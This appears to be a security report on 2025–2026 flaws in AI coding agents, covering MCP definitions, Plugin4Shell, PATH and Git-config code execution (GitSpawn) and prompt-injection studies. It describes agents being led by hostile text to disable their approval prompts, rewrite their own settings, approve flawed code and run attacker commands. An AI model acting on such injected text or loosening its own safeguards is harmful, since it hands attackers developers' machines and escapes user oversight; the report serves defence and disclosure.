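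Wiz found the flaw on 17 April 2026 and reported it three days later. Amazon deployed a fix on 12 May, the flaw received the number CVE-2026-12957 on 23 June, and Wiz published its account on 26 June. Amazon Q now warns developers about an untrusted MCP server and lets them inspect the command and reject it before it runs.

Amazon and Wiz disagree about what happened before the fix. Amazon says in its AWS advisory, *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), that the user had to trust the workspace when prompted. Wiz describes no prompt and no check of whether the editor trusted the folder. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, reports a narrower version of Wiz's position, that there was no separate consent step for the MCP servers. If Amazon is right, a developer who declined to trust the folder was safe. Wiz doesn't describe testing that case. A developer who trusted the folder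 in order to start work was vulnerable under both accounts.

The faulty code was in Language Servers for AWS, a component that Amazon also bundles with its plugins for JetBrains, Eclipse and Visual Studio. Version 1.65.0 fixes the flaw that Wiz found. AWS recommends 1.69.0, which also fixes CVE-2026-12958. In that flaw, the component failed to check symbolic links (files that point to other files) that led outside the trusted folder. The component normally updates itself unless the customer's network blocks the update.

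Wiz lists similar flaws in other products, including Cursor (MCPoison) and Windsurf, another code editor with an agent. It also lists one in Visual Studio Code from 2020 and one in an extension for that editor from 2021. Editors were therefore running commands from project files before coding agents became common, and MCP added another file that could contain such commands.

### Plugin4Shell and the unchecked version

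Plugins let developers install hooks, MCP servers and skills as a single package. A plugin marketplace is a catalogue in which each entry gives the repository that holds a plugin. The repository's owner could change the plugin after a review, so an entry can also pin the plugin to a commit hash, a 40-character identifier for one exact snapshot of the code. An agent that honours the pin should install only the reviewed snapshot.

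AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell*, published on 17 September 2026, shows that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI asked Git for a plugin's pinned commit but never checked what Git had put on the disk. A branch in Git is a named line of development, and its name can look exactly like a commit hash. If a request matches both a branch and a commit, Git chooses the branch. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore name a branch after the pinned hash, put different code in it and make it the repository's default. The agent would install that code but report the reviewed version. In Gemini CLI, a default branch named `FETCH_HEAD` took precedence over the label of the same name that Git gives to whatever it has just downloaded.

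The fix is a short check after the download that compares the commit on disk with the pinned commit and stops the installation if they differ, as Constantin explains in *Plugin4Shell* (2026). The makers responded unevenly. The table shows the situation in late September 2026, based on AIR Security's account and Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026), which compares that account with the makers' own pages.

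| Agent | First fixed version | What the maker published |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Code | 2.1.179, released 16 June 2026 | Release notes that don't mention the fix |
| Codex | 0.146.0 | A changelog entry, "Verify Git plugin SHA checkouts" |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported | No changelog entry for such a check |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | No advisory; Google told AIR Security that it would not patch the program |

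Google said it isn't fixing the flaw because it is retiring Gemini CLI, so the program's remaining business and API customers are still exposed. Digital Matters found no CVE number and no advisory from any of the four makers, so companies can't rely on the usual vulnerability lists to find affected machines. The version number for Claude Code comes from AIR Security, which says Anthropic confirmed it.

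AIR Security calls the attack "zero-click" and says that it affected millions of agents, but the victim must already have the plugin or choose to install it. The attacker must also control the plugin's repository, whether as its author, through a stolen maintainer account or as a later owner. Sakis notes in *Plugin4Shell* (2026) that an existing installation changes without any action by the victim only where automatic plugin updates are on. AIR Security acknowledges that a marketplace could block the branch-name trick by accepting only hosts that reject branch names shaped like hashes, which in practice means GitHub. By the same reasoning, plugins hosted on GitHub were not open to that version of the attack, although the restriction doesn't help users of Gemini CLI.

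The figure of millions therefore reflects how many people use the four agents, and the number of exposed installations may be much smaller. The company sells a plugin marketplace and a filter, and says that neither product's customers were affected. In earlier research, it counted 925 skills that were hijacked through their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents. That count is the company's own, but if it is right, attackers can often meet the hardest precondition.

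### Files reviewed as data and run as code

In each of these cases, a file that looks like a record of preferences determines which program runs. Donenfeld and Vanunu argue that developers see project configuration as metadata and so rarely examine it as closely as source code. A server definition may be three lines long, with a harmless name and the path of a script. A reviewer has to know that the agent will run that script when someone opens the folder, and has to read the script too. Codex's review of hooks only partly solves this problem, because it covers the hook's definition but not the contents of any file the definition refers to.

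Plugin4Shell fits the pattern less well, because the reviewers knew they were approving code and may have read all of it. They recorded their approval as a hash in a catalogue, but the agent passed that hash to Git as a name that someone else could claim, so reading the plugin more closely would not have helped.

None of the disclosures establishes how often anyone has used these flaws against real targets. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, marked exploitation as "none" in the record for CVE-2025-59536, but it did so within hours of the flaw's publication. Amazon's advisory doesn't mention any attacks. Datadog Security Labs cites three malicious npm packages that installed `SessionStart` hooks in Claude Code. Those packages used hooks as Anthropic designed them, so they are not evidence that anyone exploited the flaws.

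Such an attack would also be hard to detect afterwards. Coding agents routinely start Git, Python and shell programs, and Datadog Security Labs warns that this makes any single warning sign unreliable. An investigator would need to know which program started, from which folder, and whether it started before the developer's first prompt.

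## Disclosed flaws in environment variables and Git settings that run programs

A reviewer who opens the right file can see the command that a hook or server definition runs, but an environment variable can determine which program runs without containing a command. When Claude Code needs Git, the operating system searches the folders listed in the variable `PATH` until it finds a program called `git`, so whoever controls `PATH` can choose the program. Other variables name a script that a program runs as it starts, or a folder or library from which it loads code.

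Some Git settings also name programs for Git to run. Coding agents call Git to learn about a project, often before the developer has typed anything, so these settings can start an attacker's program.

### A substitute for Git

In its Claude Code test, Datadog Security Labs used the project's `.claude/settings.json` to put a repository folder containing a script called `git` at the front of `PATH`. Once the researchers had trusted the project, Claude Code applied the variable and made its usual startup calls to Git. The system found the script before the real program and ran it with the developer's access. The script wrote a line to a log and passed the call to the real Git, so Claude Code received correct output and continued normally.

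A reviewer searching this repository for hooks and MCP servers would find none. The variable was only a list of folders, and the script was an ordinary tracked file, so a normal clone would include both. Claude Code could prevent this substitution by locating Git before applying the repository's variables and then calling Git by its full path.

That change would leave other variables open to the same abuse. `BASH_ENV` names a file that the Bash shell runs before a script. `NODE_OPTIONS` can make Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs, load an extra file, and `PYTHONPATH` adds folders where Python looks for code. These variables take effect only when the agent starts the matching program, perhaps to run the project's tests. Datadog's researchers also suggest searching projects for `LD_PRELOAD`, which can load a chosen library into a program on Linux, and for names that begin with `DYLD_`,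 which can do the same on macOS.

An agent's maker could block all of these names and still miss others. Any program can be written to run code specified in an environment variable, and a coding agent may start any program the developer has installed. A complete blocklist would have to cover all of those programs and their future versions. Allowing only known names, as Claude Code does before the user trusts a folder, is safer, but applying that rule to trusted projects would break those that need their own variables to build or run tests.

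The Codex flaw that Check Point reported in 2025 involved `CODEX_HOME`, a Codex-specific variable that sets where the program looks for its configuration. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-61260* (2026) records that Codex loaded a project's `.env` file, which sets environment variables, without prompting the user. A repository could therefore point `CODEX_HOME` at one of its own folders. Check Point Research found that Codex then treated the configuration there as authoritative and started the MCP servers it listed. The researchers used this to open a reverse shell without triggering a prompt.

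Codex trusted a server entry based on its presence and did not check whether it had changed, so an attacker could get a harmless entry accepted and replace its command later. BeyondMachines names version 0.23.0 as the fix, but INCIBE lists that version as vulnerable, so upgrading to a later version is safer.

Cursor had a related flaw that an attacker could exploit without setting a variable. Mindgard, an AI security company, found that when Cursor loaded a project, it looked for Git in several places, including the project's own folder. If the repository contained a program with the right name at its top level, Cursor ran it. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, thought this probably happened because Cursor requested `git` without a full path and Windows checked the project folder. According to The Hacker News (2026), Mindgard reported the flaw on 15 December 2025 and published the details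 seven months later, when Cursor had still not released a patch or an advisory.

### How a Git setting starts a program

Git keeps a repository's local settings in `.git/config`, inside the project folder. One of them, `core.fsmonitor`, can hold a command that reports which files have changed, so Git doesn't have to check every file in a large repository. Git runs this command when it refreshes the index, its record of tracked files. Both `git status` and `git diff` trigger a refresh.

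An agent that calls `git status` at startup runs whatever helper program is named in the repository's settings. Permission rules don't apply because there is no tool call, and the helper runs outside any sandbox that covers only the model's commands.

Microsoft's Visual Studio Code had this flaw before version 1.63.1, as did JetBrains' code editors before 2021.3.1. Nizry later found it in Claude Code, which ran `git status` before showing the trust dialog. Anthropic's first fix, in version 2.0.34, delayed that command until the user had answered the dialog. Nizry found that version 2.0.50 still ran five other Git commands before the dialog, and he looked for a setting that would make one of them run code.

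Nizry's first attempts failed. Git can start a program to display long output, but only in an interactive terminal, which Claude Code's call did not provide. Git can also use an outside program to compare files, but the `git log` command that Claude Code ran did not allow this. He then found one setting that makes `git log` check the signatures on commits and another that names the program to do the checking. Together, these settings made Git run a program from the repository before the dialog appeared. Version 2.0.71 fixed this along with the settings-file flaws that Nizry had found.

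### GitSpawn

*Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (paddo, 2026) reports that the `core.fsmonitor` flaw returned to Claude Code in June 2026. It was one of eight flaws in GitSpawn, a set of findings that Francisco Rosales of the security company Manifold Security published on 1 September. *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the flaws affected seven coding agents and that four of the flaws had no patch on the day of publication.

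An attacker can use these flaws only if the developer receives the repository as files with its `.git` directory included. Cloning doesn't expose the developer, because Git creates a new `.git/config` on their machine instead of copying the sender's. *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack* (Blake, 2026) quotes Manifold's examples of how such a folder could arrive, which are a shared ZIP file, a shared drive, a synchronised folder and a USB stick.

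This makes GitSpawn much harder to spread than the `PATH` attack, which works through a cloned repository. But the `PATH` attack works only if the developer trusts the folder, and several of the GitSpawn flaws did not require that. The people most exposed to GitSpawn are those who receive whole project folders from clients, contractors or colleagues and start an agent to find out what is in them.

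The table gives the latest status reported in September 2026. It draws on the published advisories and on two summaries of Manifold's results, grith's *A Git Config Key Ran Code in Seven Coding Agents* and Hyrax's *GitSpawn* (2026). Most of the timings come from Heaton's *The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it* (2026). Both grith and Hyrax sell security products, but the official records confirm the version numbers for Codex and Goose.

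| Agent | When the helper ran | Fix |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Code, first flaw | Before the user accepted the trust dialog | 2.1.196 |
| Claude Code, `ultrareview` flaw | At startup, before the trust dialog | None in 2.1.252; later versions contain a likely fix |
| Codex | While collecting Git information, with no permission prompt | Command-line version 0.131.0; desktop version 26.519.22136 on macOS and 26.519.21041 on Windows |
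| Cursor | With no permission prompt | Patched by 1 September |
| Goose | When the user ran `goose review`, with no trust prompt | 1.44.0 |
| Grok Build | At the first keystroke | None in 1.0.13 |
| Hermes Agent | Before the trust prompt, or after the first message; accounts differ | In the source code since 2 September, but not in release 0.21.0 |
| Qwen Code | Before the user signed in | None in 0.22.3 |

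Blake lists Codex among the agents still vulnerable at publication, but OpenAI's own record gives fixed versions. For Hermes Agent, HOL's *CVE-2026-71963* places the attack before the first prompt, while VulnCheck's *Hermes Agent 0.18.2* says the user had to send a message first. If VulnCheck is right, a developer who opened the folder without sending a message was safe. The flaw in Goose was narrower because it depended on one command, `goose review`. OSV's *CVE-2026-72718* (2026) explains that this command called `git diff` to collect the changes, and the helper ran before Goose contacted a model.

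Other researchers had already reported five of the eight flaws, one of them on the same day as Manifold, according to Hyrax. These independent discoveries suggest attackers could find the flaws too. The earlier reports didn't always lead to a fix. Someone reported the Grok Build flaw on 1 July, and the maker closed that report as informative. It closed Manifold's report two weeks later as a duplicate. Anthropic matched the `ultrareview` report to an internal ticket in July, but Rosales could still exploit the flaw in version 2.1.252. Manifold tried six times to reach the makers of Hermes Agent but received no assessment of its report. The makers merged a fix the day after publication.

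HOL found no public evidence that anyone had attacked Hermes users through the flaw.

### OpenAI's three advisories

On the same day as GitSpawn, OpenAI published three advisories describing different Git settings that could make Codex run a program outside its sandbox. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19592* (2026), which reproduces OpenAI's description, covers `core.fsmonitor` in the command-line program and the desktop application.

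The other two affected only the desktop application. In OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19590* (2026), the setting was `core.hooksPath`, which names the folder where Git looks for its own hooks. Git runs these scripts at events such as a commit, and they are separate from the hooks in an agent's settings. In OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19593* (2026), one setting defined a filter, a program that Git uses to convert a file's contents, and another, `attr.tree`, told Git where to find the rules for applying filters. Codex checked the state of the files as soon as the user opened the folder, so Git could run the filter without a trust prompt, a permission prompt or any contact with a model.

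These two findings came from Pwn2Own, a contest in which researchers demonstrate previously unknown flaws. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting Remote Code* (2026) credits Sina Kheirkhah with the `core.hooksPath` flaw, and a companion notice credits Satoki Tsuji of Ikotas Labs with the filter flaw. OpenAI received reports of both flaws on 2 June 2026, three months before Manifold published GitSpawn.

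The filter flaw has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, and the other two score 7.3. Much of the difference comes from how the attacks were classified. The filter flaw was scored as exploitable over a network without any action by the victim, but by OpenAI's description, the victim must open a folder that arrived with its Git settings intact. The other two were scored as local attacks that depend on the user, which fits all three flaws better. The filter flaw is easier to exploit because it needs no trust prompt, but a company that ranked its patches by score alone would overestimate how much more severe it is.

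### Why the 2022 safeguard did not help

Justin Steven, a security researcher, described the abuse of `core.fsmonitor` in 2022. His advisory focused on bare repositories, which hold Git's data without a working copy of the project's files. An attacker can commit a bare repository's files in a subfolder of an ordinary project, and a clone copies them like any others. This gets around the limit on delivery. If the agent or the developer later runs Git in that subfolder, Git may read the attacker's settings.

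Git 2.38.0, released in October 2022, added an optional setting called `safe.bareRepository`. When it is set to `explicit`, Git refuses to use a bare repository that it finds by itself. In grith's tests, the setting blocked a buried bare repository but did not stop GitSpawn, which uses an ordinary repository. For the GitSpawn test, grith used Git 2.43.0 on Ubuntu and a folder that arrived with a harmless test command in its `.git/config`. The command ran both with Git's standard settings and with `safe.bareRepository` set to `explicit`. It did not run when the `git status` call itself replaced `core.fsmonitor` with an empty value.

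Git's developers regard settings that run programs as features and told Steven they had no plans to change them. The makers of coding agents therefore have to protect their own calls to Git.

### How the agents' fixes compare

Visual Studio Code now waits for the user to trust a folder before it runs Git there. This protects against every Git setting that can run a program, provided the editor makes no Git calls before the user answers. Anthropic's first fix for Nizry's report postponed only `git status`, so he could use `git log` instead.

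Manifold recommends overriding the dangerous setting in each background Git call. A value given on Git's command line takes precedence over the repository's value, so the helper doesn't run even if the agent calls Git before the trust prompt. grith searched the program files of Claude Code 2.1.263, 2.1.265 and 2.1.266 and found text that clears `core.fsmonitor`, disables Git's hooks and turns on the 2022 safeguard. Claude Code probably adds these values when it calls Git, which would explain how Anthropic closed the `ultrareview` flaw. But the search doesn't prove that every call includes them, and grith didn't retest the flaw. The same search found neither `core.fsmonitor` nor the 2022 safeguard in Codex 0.153.4, so OpenAI must have fixed its program in another way.

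Overriding one Git setting still leaves others that can run programs, and the same is true of blocking one environment variable. The fix for Hermes Agent overrides the file-monitoring helper, Git's hooks, the programs that supply passwords, and the programs that display or edit text. It also adds two options to commands that show differences between files, because Git can call one outside program to compare files and another to convert them to text. In the developers' tests, using only one option left the other program able to run. HOL reports that the developers tried ten ways Git can start a program automatically and blocked all ten.

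Clearing `core.fsmonitor` in the global Git settings does not give a developer with an unpatched agent the same protection, because a repository's value overrides the global one. Automatically generated advice on OpenCVE still suggests it. She can make a fresh clone from a source she trusts, or read `.git/config` in a text editor before starting the agent. Any entry that names a program is suspect, but HOL warns that a folder can be dangerous even if a search for the best-known settings finds nothing.

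## Experiments on agents that rewrite their own configuration

In most of the flaws above, the attacker had to deliver the poisoned setting, usually in a repository, a plugin or a shared folder. A coding agent that can write to its own settings files can make the change for the attacker, who only has to put text where the agent will read it, such as in an instruction file in a Downloads folder.

While doing something the developer asked for, the agent reads hostile text and follows its instructions by editing its own settings file. The agent then applies the new value, often the next time it starts, as if the developer had chosen it.

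Text from a GitHub issue gains authority when an agent copies it into a settings file. A coding agent sends the model a list of messages, each labelled with a role. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* shows the request that the editor sends when a developer asks about an issue. The built-in instructions are labelled `system`, the developer's question is labelled `user`, and the text of the issue is labelled `tool`. AI companies train their models to give `tool` messages less weight when instructions conflict. Once the same text is in a settings file, nothing marks it as having come from an issue, and the program may act on it without calling the model.

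*What's in Your Agent's Context?* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes two forms of what it calls context privilege escalation. Text can move to a more trusted role, or to a place where it lasts longer and reaches further. For example, a tool's output disappears when the session ends, but text saved in the user configuration remains.

### Three disclosures from 2025

GitHub Copilot's agent in Visual Studio Code could create and edit project files without approval, and it wrote changes straight to disk instead of holding them for review. In Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, the researcher who found the flaw describes how this led to a search for a project setting that would make such edits dangerous. Adding the `chat.tools.autoApprove` line to `.vscode/settings.json` turned off every confirmation, so an attacker could use hostile text to make Copilot add that line and then run any command.

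Intruder's *CVE-2025-53773* (2025) lists a publication date of 12 August 2025 and a severity of 7.8 out of 10. Cyber Security News' *GitHub Copilot RCE Vulnerability* recommends updating Visual Studio 2022 to get the fix. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give the flaw a different number, CVE-2025-62222, in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*.

Cursor's flaw, CVE-2025-54135, involved `.cursor/mcp.json`, the file that lists MCP servers. Cursor asked for approval before its agent edited an existing copy of this file, but not before the agent created one. In a project without the file, hostile text could get the agent to create it with a server definition, and Cursor would start the program named there. The text could arrive in a message on a public Slack channel that the developer had asked the agent to summarise. *Cuckoo Attack* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) dates the report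 to 7 July 2025 and the disclosure to 1 August, and gives a severity of 8.6. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 1.3.9.

Kiro, a code editor from Amazon Web Services with a built-in agent, had the same weakness soon after its release in the summer of 2025. Injected text could get the agent to extend its own list of commands that run without approval, or to add an MCP server. Amazon has since fixed the weakness.

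The Copilot setting only removed a safeguard, so the attacker still needed the model to issue a command afterwards. The Cursor file started a program without a further command from the model.

### Where the hostile text comes in

In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined eight widely used coding agents, whose names they withheld, and grouped the ways to attack them by how much the attacker must control. An attacker who controls the whole project folder can plant rule files, which hold standing instructions that the agent adds to its requests. All eight agents accepted rule files. An attacker who controls only part of the project, such as a third-party library, can put instructions in a file's contents or name. File names can carry instructions because three of the agents included a list of the project's files in every prompt.

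An attacker's other two routes are outside the project. One is web content, including search results and GitHub issues, which anyone can publish. The other is the text that an MCP server or editor extension gives the model to describe the tools it provides. This route works only if the developer has installed the server or extension.

This classification helps explain why settings files matter so much. If an attacker who controls only a web page gets the agent to write one settings file, the attacker then has roughly the same power as someone who controls the project folder.

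Lee and colleagues ran commands without user approval through five of the eight agents in their default settings, though not every attack chain involved a settings file. Two of the chains that did probably used the Copilot and Cursor flaws disclosed in 2025. One agent kept its approval switch, `chat.tools.autoApprove`, in the project, and another started whatever its `mcp.json` named. Someone else had already reported both flaws to the makers. These two findings confirm the 2025 disclosures but may not add two more vulnerable products to the list.

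### Planting a command during an installation

The *Cuckoo Attack* experiment used a task in which the developer expects the agent to edit a settings file. The researchers copied a real MCP server's repository and added an instruction to its README, which explains how to install the server. The developer gives the agent the copy's address and asks it to install the server. The agent has to add the server's start command to `mcp.json`, so the edit looks right, but the agent also follows the added instruction and includes a command that downloads and runs the attacker's script. Whenever the editor starts the server, the attacker's command runs first, and then the real server starts normally.

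The researchers tried this on nine combinations of agent and editor, including Cline and GitHub Copilot in Visual Studio Code, Windsurf, Zed and Cursor. The models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, dated from 2025 or earlier. The planted command ran in eight of the nine combinations. Cursor's agent wrote to the file, but the command didn't run. The researchers suspect that Cursor filters out entries that chain one command to another.

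The agent could change the file with its editing tool in six of the nine combinations, and by running a terminal command in all nine. A control that covers only the editing tool would therefore still let the agent change the file from the terminal.

With automatic approval off, the developer had to approve between one and five actions. Cline required up to four approvals, only one of which concerned the planted instruction. With automatic approval on, seven of the eight combinations that offered it required no approvals.

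The models caught some versions of the attack. Claude 4 refused a command that openly described its contents as malicious, and agents often left out a download from an unrelated web address. They accepted a similar download when the address resembled the server's name, so the result depends on how carefully the attacker writes the instruction. *Cuckoo Attack* marks each combination as a success or a failure without reporting the number of attempts, so eight out of nine is a count of products and not a success rate.

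They also surveyed AI editor users about whether they hand such tasks to agents. The main text reports 124 respondents and the appendix reports 112. About 80% had let an agent set up a development environment from a README or were willing to, and 73% said the same about editor settings. Of the 64 respondents who used automatic approval, 49 understood the risk, and 44 of those 49 said they would or might keep using it.

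The researchers found respondents through professional networks and public forums, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general. They also asked about agents and configuration tasks, not about installing software from a stranger's copy of a repository. The survey supports the claim that developers delegate configuration tasks to agents, but it doesn't measure how many would fall for the attack.

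### Testing the whole loop

In September 2026, Li and colleagues reported tests of 12 agents, including Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cline and Goose. With permission prompts turned off, ten of the 12 could edit their own configuration files. Claude Code and Aider, an open-source agent that runs in a terminal, still asked the user first.

For the main experiment, the researchers built a tool that traces where each agent gets the text it sends to the model. The tool placed a random marker in each suspected source and checked whether the marker appeared in the agent's requests. This confirmed 282 sources, 97 of which were settings in configuration files. The rest included skills, descriptions of MCP servers, file names and memory files, in which an agent keeps instructions for later sessions. The tool then paired sources wherever text could move from one to another that was more trusted or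 longer-lived, which gave 1,761 possible routes.

The tool tested each route in two sessions. In the first, it put an instruction in the weaker source, telling the agent to copy a message into the stronger one. The message was a harmless request, such as to run a "hello world" script. The tool then deleted the original instruction but kept whatever the agent had written. In the second session, it gave the agent an unrelated task, such as summarising the repository, and checked whether the copied message loaded and whether the agent acted on it.

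With GPT-5.5, the message loaded on 1,315 routes and the agent acted on it in 1,034, or nearly 59% of all routes. With GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model, the figures were 1,284 and 1,028. The larger model's extra ability made almost no difference to how often the agent acted on the message.

These percentages are shares of routes, so 59% doesn't mean that 59% of attacks would succeed against a given developer. An attacker needs only one route that works. Some routes failed because the source could hold only a short value or loaded only when the user had turned on a certain feature. The total also combines settings with memory files and skills, and Li and colleagues don't give a separate rate for settings. On the 281 routes where the message loaded but had no effect, the model had a chance to ignore it, which it would not have had with a hook or server definition.

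One of their demonstrations worked even though the model recognised the attack. A maintainer who has allowed Cline to read and edit files, but not to run commands, asks it to look at a GitHub issue. He warns it about prompt injection and tells it to print any hostile instruction instead of following it. The model spots the instruction and prints it. But Cline finds tool calls by looking for certain tags in the model's reply, and the quoted text contains those tags, so Cline treats it as two requests to write files.

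The first file contains instructions to approve the attacker's future code changes without review. The second is a new version of Cline's configuration in the maintainer's home directory, which lets commands and MCP tools run without approval. If the maintainer later asks Cline to check another issue from the same attacker, that issue can make Cline run commands. The fault lay in how the program read the reply, so a better-trained model would not have prevented this. Li and colleagues made the attack work with GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

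The researchers reported their findings to the makers of all 12 agents. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged the findings, and new versions of Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline reduce the risk.

### When two agents share a folder

Many developers run more than one agent on the same project. Each agent treats the others' settings as ordinary project files, so a rule that makes it ask before editing its own settings may not cover theirs.

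Li and colleagues demonstrated this with Claude Code and Aider. A maintainer keeps Aider running in the background in a mode that watches the project's files and treats any code comment with a particular marker as a request from the user, no matter who added it. The maintainer uses Claude Code for larger jobs, such as reviewing recent changes.

The attacker submits a harmless code change but hides an instruction at the end of a commit message, past the point where GitHub's default view cuts the message off. The maintainer merges the change and then asks Claude Code to correct the formatting of some files. At startup, Claude Code collects the five most recent commit messages and includes them in the model's system-level instructions. The hidden text looks like a formatting rule, so the model follows it and adds the specified comment to a JavaScript file.

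Aider detects the changed file, finds its marker, and follows the comment by adding a rule to `.claude/settings.json` that allows shell commands. Claude Code applies the new rule and then runs matching commands without a permission prompt. Claude Code's protection against editing its own settings doesn't prevent this, because Aider made the edit.

The demonstration requires Aider to be running with its file watcher on, which is unusual. The researchers don't report how often the model followed the commit message. But agents can influence each other in simpler ways, because many read the same files. Nine of the 12 agents load skills from a shared folder, `~/.agents/skills`, so a skill that one of them writes there can reach the other eight. Cline reads rule files meant for Cursor and Windsurf, and OpenCode reads those meant for Claude Code.

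An agent can also lose instructions this way. Kimi CLI looks for skills in an ordered list of folders, some named after other agents, and uses only the first one that exists. If hostile text gets an agent to create an empty folder near the top of the list, Kimi CLI stops loading the developer's real skills.

### Experiments on the first step

The best-known figure in this area, a success rate of up to 84%, comes from *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the study that eWeek reported on. The experiment tested only whether hostile text leads an agent to run a command. The researchers put an instruction in a rule file, loaded the file into a project and asked Cursor 1.2.2 and GitHub Copilot in Visual Studio Code 1.102 to refactor the code according to the rules.

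The researchers ran each of their 314 hostile instructions once in nine configurations, for a total of 2,826 runs. Cursor, set to choose the model automatically, ran a matching command in 66.9% to 84.1% of cases across five projects. In a comparison of products and models on one of those projects, Cursor's rate was 76.8% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 69.1% with Claude 4 Sonnet, while Copilot's was 41.1% and 52.2% with the same two models. The order of the models reversed between the two products, so the result depends on the program around the model as well as on the model itself.

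Both products ran with automatic approval on and no blocked commands. The researchers counted a run as a success if the agent executed the target command, even if the command didn't finish. They checked 339 runs by hand and found that 89.6% of the successful attacks had been fully carried out.

The wording of the hostile instruction affected the success rate more than the wording of the developer's request. In a smaller test with 20 instructions, the attack succeeded 15 to 19 times with each of five versions of the developer's request. Of two less persuasive versions of the hostile text, one never succeeded and the other succeeded once. The high success rates therefore apply to text that presents the command as a required first step in debugging, and a model can learn to distrust such text.

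The experiment didn't test whether anything carried over to a later session, but the effects of some commands would have. In one example, Copilot changed the shell's startup file, which can set environment variables for every program the developer later starts from a terminal. Instructions of this kind, meant to give an attacker lasting access, succeeded in 62.7% of runs. The team's May 2026 article on the "attacker's shell" repeats these results without testing newer models.

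*Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, March 2026) compares seven programs that connect models to MCP servers, using tests run in November 2025. In the four attacks tested, a malicious server's tool descriptions contained instructions to read sensitive files, log the user's activity, show a disguised link, or download and run a script. None of the attacks edited a settings file, though one was meant to read Cursor's `mcp.json`, which may hold credentials.

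Of the 28 combinations of program and attack, the researchers judged 16 safe, seven partly safe and five unsafe. Cursor accounted for four of the unsafe results and Cline for the other. Claude Code, tested with Claude Sonnet 4.5, was safe against three attacks and partly safe against the attempt to read files. It was safe against one of the three because a terminal doesn't display disguised links. Several programs were safe only because the model refused, so they might do worse with another model.

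### How far the results can be compared

The table sets out what each study counted.

| Study | Agents | Models | Tests | What counted as success | Result |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Liu, Zhao and colleagues | Cursor, GitHub Copilot | Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Cursor's automatic choice | 2,826 single runs | Agent ran the target command | 41% to 84% |
| *Cuckoo Attack* | Nine agent and editor pairs | GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Doubao Seed 1.6, Qwen3 | Attempts not stated | Planted command ran when the server started | Eight of nine pairs |
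| Lee and colleagues | Eight, unnamed | Not stated | One or more attack chains per agent | Command ran without approval | Five of eight agents |
| Huang and colleagues | Seven MCP clients | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and others | 28 combinations | Attack completed undetected | Five of 28 |
| Li and colleagues | 12 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude 4.6 and others | 1,761 routes per main model | Later session acted on the copied text | 1,034 routes with GPT-5.5 |

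Cursor's result in the *Cuckoo Attack* experiment shows that a file edit and an executed command can occur separately. Only Li and colleagues measured both stages across a large number of cases. Their figure for loaded messages is the relevant one for whether an agent will change its settings. The 84% figure applies to an agent that already has permission to run anything.

Permissive settings raise the rates, but some attacks work without them. In another demonstration by Li and colleagues, Claude Code ran in its default mode and the developer reviewed its actions. She asked it to copy a website's design, and the site's source archive contained a malicious skill. Claude Code loaded the skill as soon as it read a file in the archive. When the model used the skill, a command inside it ran without an approval prompt, because the developer had already approved the same programs for legitimate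 steps in that session.

Few of the experiments include a comparison run without the attack. Li and colleagues included one when they tested Codex as an automatic code reviewer. A contributor's change contained a serious flaw and a file named `AGENTS.override.md`, which Codex loads in place of the project's own instructions. Codex skipped the flawed code and approved the change when the file was present, but reported the flaw when it was absent. A comparison matters less when the attack plants a download command, since an agent is unlikely to add such a command by chance.

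Of these studies, only the one by Li and colleagues used models released in 2026. The loop still worked on them, though results varied between models in the same program. Claude Code acted on the copied text on 38 of 51 routes with GPT-5.5, 40 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 31 with Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini CLI acted on it on 65 of 102 routes with GPT-5.5, the same number as with the much older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Resistance to hostile text also varied between models in 2025. The Stack reports that GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin found Claude Sonnet 4 the most resistant model in his tests, but could still trick it reliably.

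None of the five studies reran the Cursor and Copilot experiments on a 2026 model, and neither product was among the 12 agents that Li and colleagues tested. Li and colleagues' results also predate GPT-6 Astra and several relevant restrictions. For example, they used Claude Code 2.1.88, which predates Anthropic's recent limits on what project files can change.

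## Reports of poisoned configuration in real attacks

In the attacks on real developers that security companies reported in 2026, the attacker usually wrote the poisoned settings file directly and waited for someone to open the folder. These attacks used hooks, editor tasks and install scripts as designed, so they didn't need the flaws described earlier. Hostile text like that used in the experiments turned up on a company's machine in October.

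### Fake job interviews

Microsoft's *Contagious Interview* (2026) describes a campaign that has targeted software developers since at least December 2022. The attackers pose as recruiters from cryptocurrency or AI companies and take a developer through a convincing series of interviews. For a coding test, she downloads a project from GitHub, GitLab or Bitbucket. In the original version of the attack, she then runs an npm package from the project that installs a backdoor, which gives the attackers continuing access to her machine.

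More recently, the attackers have put the command in `.vscode/tasks.json`, which defines tasks for Visual Studio Code. When the developer opens the project, the editor prompts her to confirm that she trusts its author, and an applicant who wants the job has a strong reason to agree. If she does, the editor runs the task, which downloads the backdoor.

The task file configures an editor rather than a coding agent, but it works much like a `SessionStart` hook. Once installed, the backdoors search for cryptocurrency wallets, password stores, cloud credentials and source code. Microsoft has detected the campaign among its customers, including media companies and business software suppliers, but does not say how many victims there are.

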